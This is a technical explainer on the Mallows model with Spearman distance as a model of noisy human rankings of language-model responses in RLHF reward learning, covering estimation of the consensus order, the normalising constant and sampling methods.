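# The Mallows model with Spearman distance for human preference rankings in reward learning

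## Why does reward learning need a model of noisy rankings?

The Mallows model with Spearman distance (MMS) is a probability model for rankings. It assumes that a group of people share one underlying order of some items, and that each person's ranking is a noisy copy of that order. A ranking is less probable the farther it is from the shared order, as measured by the sum of squared differences in rank. In reward learning, the items are a language model's responses to a single prompt, and people rank them so that a machine can later judge other responses in their place.

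Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer, so developers learn rewards from people. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer samples several responses to a prompt from a language model and asks annotators to compare or rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns from these judgements to give any response a single numerical score. The developer then trains the language model with a learning algorithm that makes responses the reward model scores highly more likely. The annotators' preferences reach the language model only through those scores, so any mistake the reward model makes about those preferences becomes part of the training target.

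Suppose a prompt has four responses, A to D. A ranking gives each response its place, with 1 for the best, so the ranking (2, 1, 4, 3) puts B first, A second, D third and C last. The consensus order, written ρ, is the central ranking around which people's rankings scatter. Annotator noise is this scatter, which comes from haste, fatigue, misreading or a near-tie between two responses. Nobody observes ρ directly, but an analyst can compute a posterior, which assigns a probability to each possible consensus order based on the rankings collected and a prior, the analyst's assumption before seeing them. Four responses have 24 possible orders, and a posterior that puts 0.95 on one of them gives much more certainty about ρ than one spread evenly over six.

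### How people rank model outputs

The standard early example is InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then ranked model outputs for a reward-model dataset of about 33,000 training prompts. To collect comparisons faster, the team showed a labeller four to nine responses at a time instead of two, then split each ranking into all its pairs. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons.

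These comparisons are not independent. If a labeller has put A above B and B above C, then "A above C" adds no information. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, this redundancy caused the reward model to overfit after a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a training step prevented the overfitting, but the loss function still treated each pair separately and had no term for the ranking as a whole.

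Ouyang and colleagues found that the labellers who produced their training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A second group, whose judgements were not used for training, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. The team calls these rates quite high, and they are similar to the 73 ± 4% agreement among researchers in an earlier project on summaries. But two people choosing at random would agree on half of all pairs, so much of the disagreement remains to be explained. For most prompts the data cannot help explain it because, to save money, the team usually had only one contractor label each comparison.

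OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, collected several rankings of the same replies. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a corpus of 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 volunteers, who wrote nearly all the assistant's replies and dragged competing replies into order of preference. The settings varied during collection. The paper lists settings of three rankings per set of replies and at most two replies per message, and a ranking of two replies is a single comparison.

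The project merged the rankings with a variant of ranked pairs, a voting rule devised by Nicolaus Tideman. For every pair of replies, the rule counts how many annotators preferred each one, then sorts these preferences by strength. It accepts them one at a time, strongest first, and skips any that would create a cycle (A above B, B above C, C above A). The accepted preferences give the final order. In the paper's example, two annotators rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. The rule first accepts "A above C" and "B above C", which have three votes each, and then "A above B", which has two. The merged order is A, B, C. It would be the same if all three annotators had ranked the replies A, B, C, so a reward model that receives only the merged order cannot learn that one of them disagreed.

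Practice since then has mostly kept to short judgements. Most alignment methods rely on pairs, as Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, observe, and where annotators supply something richer, developers typically cut it down to pairs. Longer lists carry more information but put a greater burden on annotators, according to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Two recent datasets show what people now collect:

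- For NVIDIA's dataset of over 40,000 samples, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, had three to five annotators compare two responses on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction. They kept the three most similar judgements, dropped the sample if even those lay more than two points apart, and averaged the rest.
- For Meta's Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, had annotators pick the best of four responses. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, against one person per prompt in two well-known earlier datasets, HH and PRISM.

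Even the four-way choices tend to be converted into pairs. For one analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) turned 3,144 such choices into 9,432 comparisons by pairing the winner with each of the three losers. The order among the losers remains unknown.

Human judgement is also now one of several sources of reward. *RubricHub* (2026) traces the move from human comparisons to rewards that a program can check, such as unit tests for code or the answer to a mathematical problem, then to rubrics, written lists of criteria, for tasks without a checkable answer. For writing and roleplay, language models usually apply such rubrics, according to *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Wang and colleagues (2025) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data. Human rankings matter most for open-ended tasks, where no test settles which response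 is better.

### From scores to choices

To learn from comparisons, a reward model needs a rule that connects its scores to what people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If responses A and B have scores s_A and s_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))).

If three responses A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0, A beats B with probability 0.73 and C with probability 0.88. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. InstructGPT and OpenAssistant both trained their reward models this way.

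The Plackett–Luce model extends the rule to whole rankings. It builds a ranking from the top: an annotator picks the best response from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on, each time with a probability proportional to the exponential of the score. For three responses,

P(A, then B, then C) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B) + exp(s_C)) × exp(s_B) / (exp(s_B) + exp(s_C)).

With the same scores, the order A, B, C has a probability of 0.665 × 0.731, or about 0.49. The reverse order, C, B, A, has a probability of 0.02. For two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions the Starling models as an early example of training with this kind of loss.

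Both models assign scores to the responses and derive an order from them, whereas the MMS estimates the order directly, without scores. None of the three explains why an annotator departs from the most probable answer. For example, equal Bradley–Terry scores fit equally well whether nobody in a group can tell A from B or half the group firmly prefers A and the other half firmly prefers B.

### Error and difference of values

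Annotators who share a standard may still rank answers differently because they make mistakes in applying it. For example, one annotator overlooks a false statement in a fluent answer, and would change the ranking if someone pointed it out. Annotators may also hold different standards, as when one wants a detailed answer and another finds the same answer too long. More care would not resolve that disagreement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists these as separate problems, which it calls label noise and preference ambiguity.

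*Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) gives every response one true utility and adds fresh random noise at each judgement, so all disagreement is error. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives each annotator a personal set of utilities and adds the noise to those. If the noise is Gumbel-distributed, each annotator follows their own Bradley–Terry model, and the average over all annotators need not correspond to any single set of scores.

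The same agreement rate can result from random errors or from labellers holding different standards. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. For simplicity, suppose all pairs are equally hard to judge. If labellers share a standard and each independently picks the better response with probability p, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.726 when p is about 0.84. If instead nobody errs but 16% of labellers hold the opposite standard, two labellers drawn at random will agree just as often. Adding a few annotators per prompt would settle which response is better in the first case, but in the second it would only give a more precise estimate of the minority's size.

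Asking the same person twice helps separate random error from differences in values. A labeller who errs at random, at the rate just worked out, would repeat only 72.6% of their choices, rather than all of them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to judge the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden, and they preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is tiny, with sampling error alone of about five percentage points, and the task, judging how an assistant uses what it remembers about a user, differs from InstructGPT's. Still, stable values do not easily explain why people changed almost a third of their choices within three days. "Slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the paper tested models only on the "much better" ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports similar evidence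 from two larger datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which the same annotators gave closely similar items scores at least 15 points apart.

There is also good evidence for the other explanation. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual annotations in two datasets and found annotators in real conflict over 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then sorted samples of these conflicts by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and an unclear prompt in about a fifth of each. Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24%. They concluded that most disagreement reflects individual taste. That may be somewhat too strong, because a difference in length between two responses doesn't show whether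 the annotator would make the same choice next week. The study also found that ordinary reward models scored the two responses about as far apart when annotators were in conflict as when they agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label.

Dataset creators remove much of this disagreement before publication. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when annotators agree perfectly, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2 with all annotations included. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report 0.890. Stricter recruitment accounts for part of the difference, but they computed the figure after removing outlying judgements and the most disputed samples, so it is a poor measure of how much annotators initially agreed.

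How much of the disagreement is error depends partly on what annotators are asked to do. OpenAssistant's guidelines told volunteers not to rank by personal belief or by length, to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, and to place a reply that admits ignorance below a correct one and above a wrong one. Instructions like these give annotators a shared standard, so the remaining disagreement is more plausibly error. InstructGPT's contractors, who had detailed instructions and a chat room for questions, do seem to have largely shared a standard, since reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for those inside it. By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries simply to choose the response they preferred, from sets the team had designed to express different values, the choices varied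 widely within every country. A single consensus order suits tasks with a shared standard much better, and a population with several standards may need several orders.

### What a trainer needs for each prompt

Where a shared order is a reasonable assumption, the trainer wants a best estimate of that order for every prompt and a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. Current methods provide the estimate but mostly discard the uncertainty. Suppose three annotators compare responses A and B, and two find A slightly better while one finds B slightly better. Under OpenAssistant's voting rule, A wins, just as it would after a unanimous vote. The HelpSteer3 procedure averages the three judgements, rounds the result to a tie and leaves the pair out of reward-model training.

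A posterior distinguishes a unanimous vote from a split one. Assume again that each annotator independently picks the better response with probability 0.84, and that before the vote either response was equally likely to be the better one. If all three annotators choose A, the probability that A is better is 0.99. If only two of them choose A, it is 0.84, the same as after a single annotator's vote for A. For four or nine responses, the same calculation requires a probability for every possible ranking under every possible consensus order, which the MMS provides.

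## How does the Mallows model with Spearman distance assign probabilities to rankings?

The MMS gives a ranking r of n responses the probability

P(r | ρ, θ) = exp(−θ d(r, ρ)) / Z(θ).

Here ρ is the consensus order, d(r, ρ) is the Spearman distance between r and ρ, and θ, the concentration, is a non-negative number that sets how tightly rankings cluster around ρ. The normalising constant Z(θ) is the sum of exp(−θ d(r, ρ)) over all n! rankings, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add to one. Every ranking is equally likely at θ = 0, and the probability of ρ increases as θ grows.

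Colin Mallows introduced the model in 1957, building it from comparisons of pairs, as *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data* (Marden, 2017) describes. A judge compares every pair of items independently. If the answers contain a cycle, the judge discards them all and starts again, until a set of answers forms a ranking. Mallows considered two rules for the pairs. In the first, the better item wins with the same probability in every pair, which gives a model based on Kendall distance, the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. In the second, the better item's chance of winning rises with the gap between the two items in the consensus ranking, as in a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced scores, which gives the MMS.

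An item k places above another in ρ wins their comparison with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2θk)). At θ = 0.1, this is 0.55 for neighbours and 0.65 for the first against the last of four responses. Marden warns that these probabilities apply only to the separate comparisons. In the finished rankings, the first response ranks above the second with probability 0.58 and above the last with probability 0.73, because discarding cycles favours comparison results that are consistent with one another.

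### Spearman distance and Kendall distance

Suppose the consensus on six responses is A, B, C, D, E, F. One annotator moves F to the top and leaves the others in order, which gives A to F the ranks (2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 1). F has overtaken five responses, so the Kendall distance from the consensus is 5. The Spearman distance, the sum of squared differences in rank, is 30 because five responses have moved by one place and F by five. A second annotator reverses the top three and the bottom three, giving C, B, A, F, E, D, with ranks (3, 2, 1, 6, 5, 4). This reverses six pairs, so the Kendall distance is 6, but the Spearman distance is only 16. The second ranking is therefore farther from the consensus than the first by Kendall distance but nearer by Spearman distance. In the MMS with θ = 0.1, the second ranking is about four times as probable as the first, a ratio of exp(1.4).

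The MMS therefore assigns much lower probability to one large misplacement than to several small ones. This suits annotators who mostly hesitate between neighbouring responses. It is less suitable for an annotator who overlooks a false statement in a fluent answer and puts the worst response first. With only four responses, the two distances never order two rankings oppositely, but Spearman distance separates some rankings that have the same Kendall distance. For example, six rankings of four responses have three reversed pairs, and their Spearman distances are 8, 10 or 12.

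Alimohammadi and Asgari (2025), in *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, object that Kendall distance counts a swap of the top two search results the same as a swap of the 91st and 92nd. Spearman distance does the same. Either swap moves two items one place each from their consensus positions, giving a distance of 2. A trainer who cares mainly about the best response would need a distance that gives more weight to places near the top.

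### A Gaussian restricted to permutations

Expanding the squares gives a simpler form of the Spearman distance:

d(r, ρ) = Σ r_i² + Σ ρ_i² − 2 Σ ρ_i r_i.

Both r and ρ contain each of the numbers 1 to n once, so each of the first two sums equals 1² + 2² + … + n², which is c_n = n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6. If ρ·r stands for the sum of the products ρ_i r_i, then

d(r, ρ) = 2(c_n − ρ·r).

For four responses, c_4 is 30. If ρ = (1, 2, 3, 4) and r = (2, 1, 4, 3), then ρ·r is 28 and the distance is 2(30 − 28) = 4. By the formula, the distance is always even and the probability of r is proportional to exp(2θ ρ·r). The likelihood depends on the data only through ρ·r, so average ranks are enough to estimate the consensus.

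The sum of squared differences is the squared straight-line distance between r and ρ as points in n-dimensional space. A Gaussian centred on ρ, with variance σ² in every direction, has a density proportional to exp(−d(r, ρ)/(2σ²)), which is the weight in the MMS with θ = 1/(2σ²). The Gaussian covers the whole space, but the MMS allows only the n! points whose coordinates are the numbers 1 to n in some order. Crispino and Antoniano-Villalobos (2019), in *Informative extended Mallows priors in the Bayesian Mallows model*, therefore call the MMS the restriction of a Gaussian to the permutations. This restriction reduces the spread in short lists. At θ = 0.1 the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 2.2 ranks, but with four responses the ranks run only from 1 to 4, and the typical (root-mean-square) error in a rank is about 1.3.

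All the permitted points have the same sum of coordinates and the same sum of squares, so they lie on a sphere. With four responses, they are the 24 corners of a truncated octahedron, a solid with six square and eight hexagonal faces. The reverse of ρ is diametrically opposite ρ, at a Spearman distance of 20, the largest possible for four responses.

### Four responses in full

The table lists every possible distance from the consensus ranking A, B, C, D, with the probabilities at θ = 0.1. The counts of rankings come from *Triangle T(n,v) read by rows*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

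| Distance from ρ | Number of rankings | Example, best first | Probability of each | Probability of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | A B C D | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| 2 | 3 | B A C D | 0.079 | 0.237 |
| 4 | 1 | B A D C | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| 6 | 4 | C A B D | 0.053 | 0.212 |
| 8 | 2 | C B A D | 0.043 | 0.087 |
| 10 | 2 | C A D B | 0.035 | 0.071 |
| 12 | 2 | D A B C | 0.029 | 0.058 |
| 14 | 4 | D A C B | 0.024 | 0.095 |
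| 16 | 1 | C D A B | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 18 | 3 | D B C A | 0.016 | 0.048 |
| 20 | 1 | D C B A | 0.013 | 0.013 |

Z is the sum of each count times exp(−0.1 d), which is 1 + 3 × 0.819 + 1 × 0.670 + 4 × 0.549 + … + 1 × 0.135 ≈ 10.38. An annotator therefore reproduces the consensus with probability 1/10.38, or 0.096, compared with 1/24, or 0.042, if the ranking were chosen uniformly at random. The consensus is the most probable single ranking, but the three rankings that differ from it by one swap of neighbours are together more than twice as likely. The annotator puts A first with probability 0.40.

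Two annotators this noisy would agree on only 54% of pairs, barely above chance. To match the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers, θ would have to be about 0.35, and an annotator would then reproduce the consensus with probability 0.29. This is only a rough guide to realistic values, because those labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time.

A fixed θ penalises a full reversal far more heavily in a longer list, because the largest possible distance, n(n² − 1)/3, rises from 20 for four responses to 240 for nine. To keep the concentration comparable in their simulations, Crispino, Mollica and colleagues drew θ from 0.15 to 0.30 for five items but from 0.0002 to 0.002 for a hundred (*Efficient and accurate inference for mixtures of Mallows models with Spearman distance*, 2022).

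The table also shows that the model always gives the same probability to rankings at the same distance from ρ. This is a limitation because swapping A and B is then as likely as swapping C and D, even if annotators find the best response obvious and the two worst ones hard to separate. For Kendall distance, a generalised Mallows model gives each position its own concentration. That extension needs a distance that splits into independent contributions from each stage of building a ranking, and Spearman distance does not.

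### Computing the normalising constant

Z depends on θ and n but not on ρ. Suppose the consensus is C, A, D, B instead of A, B, C, D. Renaming the responses in both the consensus and an annotator's ranking reorders the squared rank differences in the sum but doesn't change their values. The 24 distances are therefore the same as in the table, whatever the consensus. Statisticians call this property right-invariance. Because of it, Z cancels when an analyst compares two candidate consensus orders at the same θ. If θ is unknown, the analyst can compute Z beforehand for a grid of θ values, as *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues, 2014) does.

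With Kendall distance, Z has a simple formula. Any ranking can be built by inserting the responses into a list one at a time, in consensus order. The second response can reverse no pairs or one, the third can reverse none, one or two, and so on, however the earlier responses are arranged. The sum over all rankings is therefore a product, (1 + q)(1 + q + q²)…, with q = exp(−θ). With Spearman distance, inserting a response above others pushes them down, and how much each push changes the distance depends on how far that response has already moved. The sum no longer separates into factors, and nobody has found a closed form for it. Z is the permanent of an n × n matrix with exp(−θ(i − j)²) in row i and column j. A permanent is a determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus, and permanents are hard to compute in general, as Zhong (2021) notes in *Mallows permutation models with L^1 and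 L^2 distances I*.

Adding up all n! terms directly soon becomes impractical. Crispino and colleagues put the limit at about 11 items, where there are already 40 million rankings. Grouping the rankings by distance, as in the table, makes the sum much shorter:

Z(θ) = Σ_d N_d exp(−θ d),

where N_d is the number of rankings at distance d from the consensus. The possible distances are even numbers from 0 to n(n² − 1)/3, so the number of terms grows in proportion to n³. (Vitelli and colleagues give a smaller maximum by mistake, one that would be 8 for four responses.) Four responses need 11 terms instead of 24, and nine need at most 121 instead of 362,880. The counts do not depend on θ, so the same list serves for every value.

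Finding the counts doesn't require listing every ranking. One of the programs in the OEIS entry assigns the ranks one at a time. For each set of responses still unranked, it tallies how many ways of ranking that set lead to each total distance. Different partial rankings that leave the same set unranked share a tally. For 20 responses, there are about a million such sets, compared with 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings.

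When Crispino and colleagues wrote their 2022 paper, the published counts stopped at 14 items. By 2024, Crispino, Mollica and Modugno could use exact counts for up to 20 items in *MSmix*, a paper on a software package for fitting these models. The limit of 20 comes more from the computation required than from any theoretical barrier, since OEIS's *A391511* gives the number of rankings at one particular distance for up to 28 items. Reward learning usually ranks four to nine responses, so Z can be computed exactly.

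### Approximations for longer lists

For longer lists, one can approximate Z by treating the distance of a random ranking from ρ as normally distributed, since its distribution approaches a normal one as n grows. The approximation is less reliable when θ is large, because nearly all of Z then comes from the few rankings close to ρ, and the normal curve fits the ends of the distribution much worse than the middle.

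Crispino and colleagues base their approximation on large deviation theory, the part of probability theory that describes how quickly the chances of rare events shrink. They write x for the distance as a fraction of its maximum and take N_d to be proportional to n! exp(n ξ(x)), where

ξ(x) = a₀ + a₁ log(x(1 − x)) + a₂ x(1 − x).

The logarithm shapes the ends of the distribution and the last term shapes the middle. The three coefficients, which vary slowly with n, were fitted to the exact counts for 4 to 14 items. Exact formulas give the counts for the four smallest and four largest distances. For example, one ranking is at distance 0 and n − 1 are at distance 2.

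An older approximation uses the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a Gaussian on the surface of a sphere. It replaces the sum over the n! points on the sphere with n! times an average over the whole surface. For four responses this gives

Z(θ) ≈ 24 (1 − exp(−20θ)) / (20θ).

At θ = 0.1, the approximation gives 10.376, and the exact value is 10.378. At θ = 1, it gives 1.20 instead of 1.44, an error of 16%. When rankings are concentrated around ρ, the average spreads the weight that belongs to ρ over the nearby surface of the sphere, most of which contains no rankings. With 14 items, Crispino and colleagues found that the approximation quickly gets worse once θ exceeds 0.015.

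They also measured how these errors affect estimates of θ. For each setting, they simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 rankings and estimated θ from each. The table gives the average absolute error of these estimates for some of the settings.

| Items | True θ | Exact counts | Large deviation | von Mises–Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 14 | 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0191 |
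| 14 | 1 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 1.158 |
| 24 | 0.01 | not available | 0.0004 | 0.0010 |
| 24 | 0.1 | not available | 0.009 | 0.022 |
| 24 | 1 | not available | 0.119 | 1.247 |

The large-deviation approximation is clearly the safer of the two, although the von Mises–Fisher formula was slightly more accurate for 20 and 24 items at some very small values of θ. The results for 14 items somewhat overstate the new method's accuracy, because its coefficients were fitted partly to the exact counts for 14 items. For 24 items, where it had no exact counts to use, its error reaches 12% of the true value at θ = 1.

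Vitelli and colleagues estimate Z by importance sampling. They draw rankings from a simpler distribution that resembles the MMS, divide each ranking's MMS weight, exp(−θ d), by its probability under the simpler distribution, and average the results. With enough draws, the estimate can be as precise as the analyst wants. In the comparison for 14 items, the estimates were generally close to the exact value, some above it and some below, but the large-deviation formula was closer at most values of θ and needed no simulation.

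Alimohammadi and Asgari instead set every matrix entry more than k places from the diagonal to zero. This ignores rankings that move some response by more than k places, which are rare when θ is large. An algorithm can then compute the permanent row by row, and they prove that its running time grows polynomially with n for any fixed θ above zero. The guarantee is of little use for short, noisy rankings. For 20 responses at θ = 0.1, their bound requires a k of about 72 for an error of 1%, which is more than the width of the matrix.

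### Drawing rankings from the model

Simulated rankings are useful for testing an estimation method against a known consensus, or for filling in the missing part of a partial ranking. When there are few items to rank, a program can list every ranking with its probability and draw from the list. The *MSmix* package offers exact sampling for up to ten items. For more than ten, it uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly proposes a change to the current ranking and accepts or rejects it based on the ratio of the two rankings' probabilities. Z cancels in that ratio, so the algorithm doesn't have to compute it.

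Zhong analyses a faster alternative, the hit-and-run algorithm, which can rearrange the whole ranking in one step. Label the responses by their place in the consensus, so that response i has consensus rank i. Each step has two parts:

1. For each response i with current rank r_i, draw a random number u_i uniformly between 0 and exp(2θ i r_i), and set b_i = log(u_i)/(2θi). This b_i is never greater than r_i, and it limits how far the response can rise.
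2. Choose uniformly among all rankings that give every response i a rank of at least b_i. To do so, give rank 1 to a random response whose limit is 1 or less, then rank 2 to a random remaining response whose limit is 2 or less, and continue down the list.

Suppose the current ranking is A, B, C, D and the limits are −3, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.9. Only A and B can take rank 1, and the draw picks B. Rank 2 must go to A, because C and D both have limits greater than 2. Either C or D can take rank 3, and if the draw picks D, the new ranking is B, A, D, C. On average, the limit is 1/(2θi) places higher than the current rank. At θ = 0.1 that is five places for A but only 1.25 for D, so responses at the bottom of the consensus seldom rise far in a single step.

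The mixing time is the number of steps an algorithm needs before its output comes close to the intended distribution from any starting point. Zhong proves that for hit-and-run it grows no faster than the logarithm of n. For example, 17 steps are enough for 100 items and θ = 1/320,000. But the proof requires θ below 1/(16n²), which is 0.004 for four responses and 0.0008 for nine. All the ranges of θ quoted above from Crispino and colleagues' simulations exceed this limit. The algorithm remains valid there, and Zhong's simulations suggest that it performs much better than Metropolis, but the logarithmic bound is unproved. Alimohammadi and Asgari's matrix method also produces samples, with a guarantee for any θ above zero.

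### Differences in notation

Papers on the Mallows model use different symbols for the concentration. Some authors write φ = exp(−θ), which makes the probability of a ranking proportional to φ^d. A φ near 1 means a lot of noise, and θ = 0.1 corresponds to φ = 0.905. Vitelli and colleagues write α/n in place of θ, so their α = 0.4 is θ = 0.1 for four responses but θ = 0.05 for eight. Alimohammadi and Asgari use β for the concentration and α for the power to which they raise the differences in rank, which is 2 for Spearman distance. The models' names vary too. Marden calls the Kendall version Mallows' φ model and the Spearman version his θ model, while Crispino and Antoniano-Villalobos call the Spearman version the rho-model.

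A more damaging mistake is to confuse a ranking, which lists the rank of each response, with an ordering, which lists the responses from best to worst. For example, the orderings B, A, C and C, A, B are opposites. As rankings of A, B and C, they are (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1), and their Spearman distance is 8, the maximum for three responses. If a program instead numbers the responses A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3 and compares the orderings directly, as (2, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 2), it computes a distance of 2, the minimum for two different rankings.

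## How is the consensus order estimated from complete rankings?

When every annotator ranks every response, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the consensus under the MMS is the Borda order, which sorts the responses by their average rank. This is the order that makes the observed rankings most probable.

### Why the answer is the Borda order

Suppose N annotators independently rank the same n responses. The probability of the whole set of rankings is the product of N MMS probabilities, and its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is

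ℓ(ρ, θ) = −N log Z(θ) − θ Σ d(r, ρ),

where the sum runs over the annotators. With each distance written as 2(c_n − ρ·r), and r̄ for the vector of average ranks, this becomes

ℓ(ρ, θ) = −N [log Z(θ) + 2θ(c_n − ρ·r̄)].

The likelihood depends on ρ only through the term ρ·r̄. The order that maximises ρ·r̄ therefore also maximises the likelihood for every positive θ.

The rearrangement inequality gives the solution. Take any candidate order ρ that contradicts the average ranks somewhere, so that response i has a better average than response j (r̄_i < r̄_j) but a worse place in ρ (ρ_i > ρ_j). Exchanging the two places changes ρ·r̄ by

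(ρ_i − ρ_j)(r̄_j − r̄_i),

which is positive because both factors are. Any order that contradicts the averages can thus be improved, and only the Borda order contradicts none of them. If two responses have the same average rank, exchanging neighbouring places between them changes nothing, and both orders are maximum-likelihood estimates.

Feigin and Cohen pointed this out in 1978, but Crispino and colleagues found that later work on the MMS had ignored it and searched through candidate orders instead. Their paper on the *MSmix* package reports a speed test on 100 simulated rankings of ten items. *MSmix* fitted the model in 0.004 seconds, while an older package, which searches for the consensus and lists all n! rankings to compute Z, took 539 seconds.

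Here is an example with five annotators and four responses.

| Annotator | Order, best first | Rank of A | Rank of B | Rank of C | Rank of D | Distance from A B C D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | B A C D | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | A C B D | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | A B D C | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | C A B D | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Average | | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

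Sorting the averages gives A, B, C, D. As a check, ρ·r̄ is 1.4 + 2 × 2.2 + 3 × 2.6 + 4 × 3.8 = 28.8, and 2(30 − 28.8) is 2.4, which matches the average distance in the last column. The next-best order is A, C, B, D, with an average distance of 3.2.

### The contrast with Kendall distance

If the model uses Kendall distance, the maximum-likelihood order is the Kemeny order, which has the fewest total pairwise disagreements with the annotators' rankings. It can differ from the Borda order. Suppose three annotators rank the responses A, B, C, D and two rank them B, C, D, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, so the Kemeny order is A, B, C, D, and OpenAssistant's voting rule would give the same result. But A's average rank is 2.2 and B's is 1.6, so the Borda order is B, A, C, D. The two annotators who put A last have more influence under Spearman distance because they ranked it three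 places lower than the majority did. This is desirable if they noticed a serious problem that the majority overlooked, but not if they were careless.

Finding the Kemeny order is NP-hard, so no known algorithm finds it quickly for every large set of rankings. Sorting doesn't work because the disagreement added by placing one response depends on where all the others go. *Consensus ranking under the exponential model* (Meilă, Phadnis and colleagues, 2012) describes a search that builds the order from the top down and abandons a partial order once a lower bound on its final total Kendall distance to the rankings exceeds the total for an alternative. In the worst case the search visits all n! orders of the n responses, but when the rankings cluster tightly it examines few partial orders that don't lead to the answer.

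This difficulty hardly matters for reward learning, because annotators rank so few responses at a time that a computer can check every order. It is better to choose between the two distances based on how well each describes annotators' mistakes.

With enough annotators, the choice of distance has little effect on the estimated order. Alimohammadi and Asgari prove that, for models based on any power of the rank differences, minimising the distance with the wrong power still recovers the true order as the number of rankings grows. Sima, Rana and Milenkovic (2024), in *Federated Aggregation of Mallows Rankings*, prove that the Borda order also recovers the centre of a Kendall model, and that the number of rankings required grows only logarithmically with the number of items. These guarantees help little in choosing a panel size. For four items, a moderate noise level (φ = 0.5) and a 5% risk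 of error, the formula of Sima and colleagues gives more than six million rankings. Alimohammadi and Asgari's printed error bound doesn't contain θ, so it can't be right when θ is close to zero, because the rankings then carry almost no information about ρ.

### Estimating the concentration

With the consensus fixed at the Borda order, setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to θ to zero gives a simple condition:

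E_θ[D] = d̄.

Here d̄ is the average distance of the observed rankings from the estimated consensus, and E_θ[D] is the average distance the model predicts at concentration θ. With N_d for the number of rankings at distance d,

E_θ[D] = Σ_d d N_d exp(−θd) / Σ_d N_d exp(−θd).

The expected distance falls as θ rises, because its derivative is minus the variance of the distance. A program can therefore find the solution by repeatedly narrowing the range of θ. For four responses, the expected distance is 10 at θ = 0, 6.9 at θ = 0.1, 2.7 at θ = 0.35 and 0.7 at θ = 1. The five annotators in the example have an average distance of 2.4, which corresponds to θ = 0.39. At that value, an annotator has a 32% chance under the model of reproducing the consensus exactly, and one of the five did.

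Five rankings are too few to estimate θ precisely. If annotator 5 had agreed with annotator 1, the average distance would have been 1.2 and the estimate 0.68. The *MSmix* paper gives a large-sample 95% interval for θ, the estimate plus or minus 1.96/√(N × variance of D). In the example the variance is about 6.9, so the interval runs from 0.06 to 0.72, or from near-random ranking to close agreement. This interval understates the uncertainty, because the formula treats the consensus as known and assumes a large sample.

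The estimate of θ also tends to be too high. Tang (2018), in *Mallows Ranking Models*, proves this for Kendall distance at every sample size, and part of the argument applies to any distance. The fitted consensus is the order with the smallest average distance from the rankings, so that average can't be larger than the average distance from the true order. It is usually smaller, because the consensus is fitted partly to noise in the rankings, and a smaller average distance gives a higher θ. If the true order in the example were A, C, B, D, the average distance from it would be 3.2, which would give θ = 0.30 instead of 0.39.

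### Unanimous annotators and single annotators

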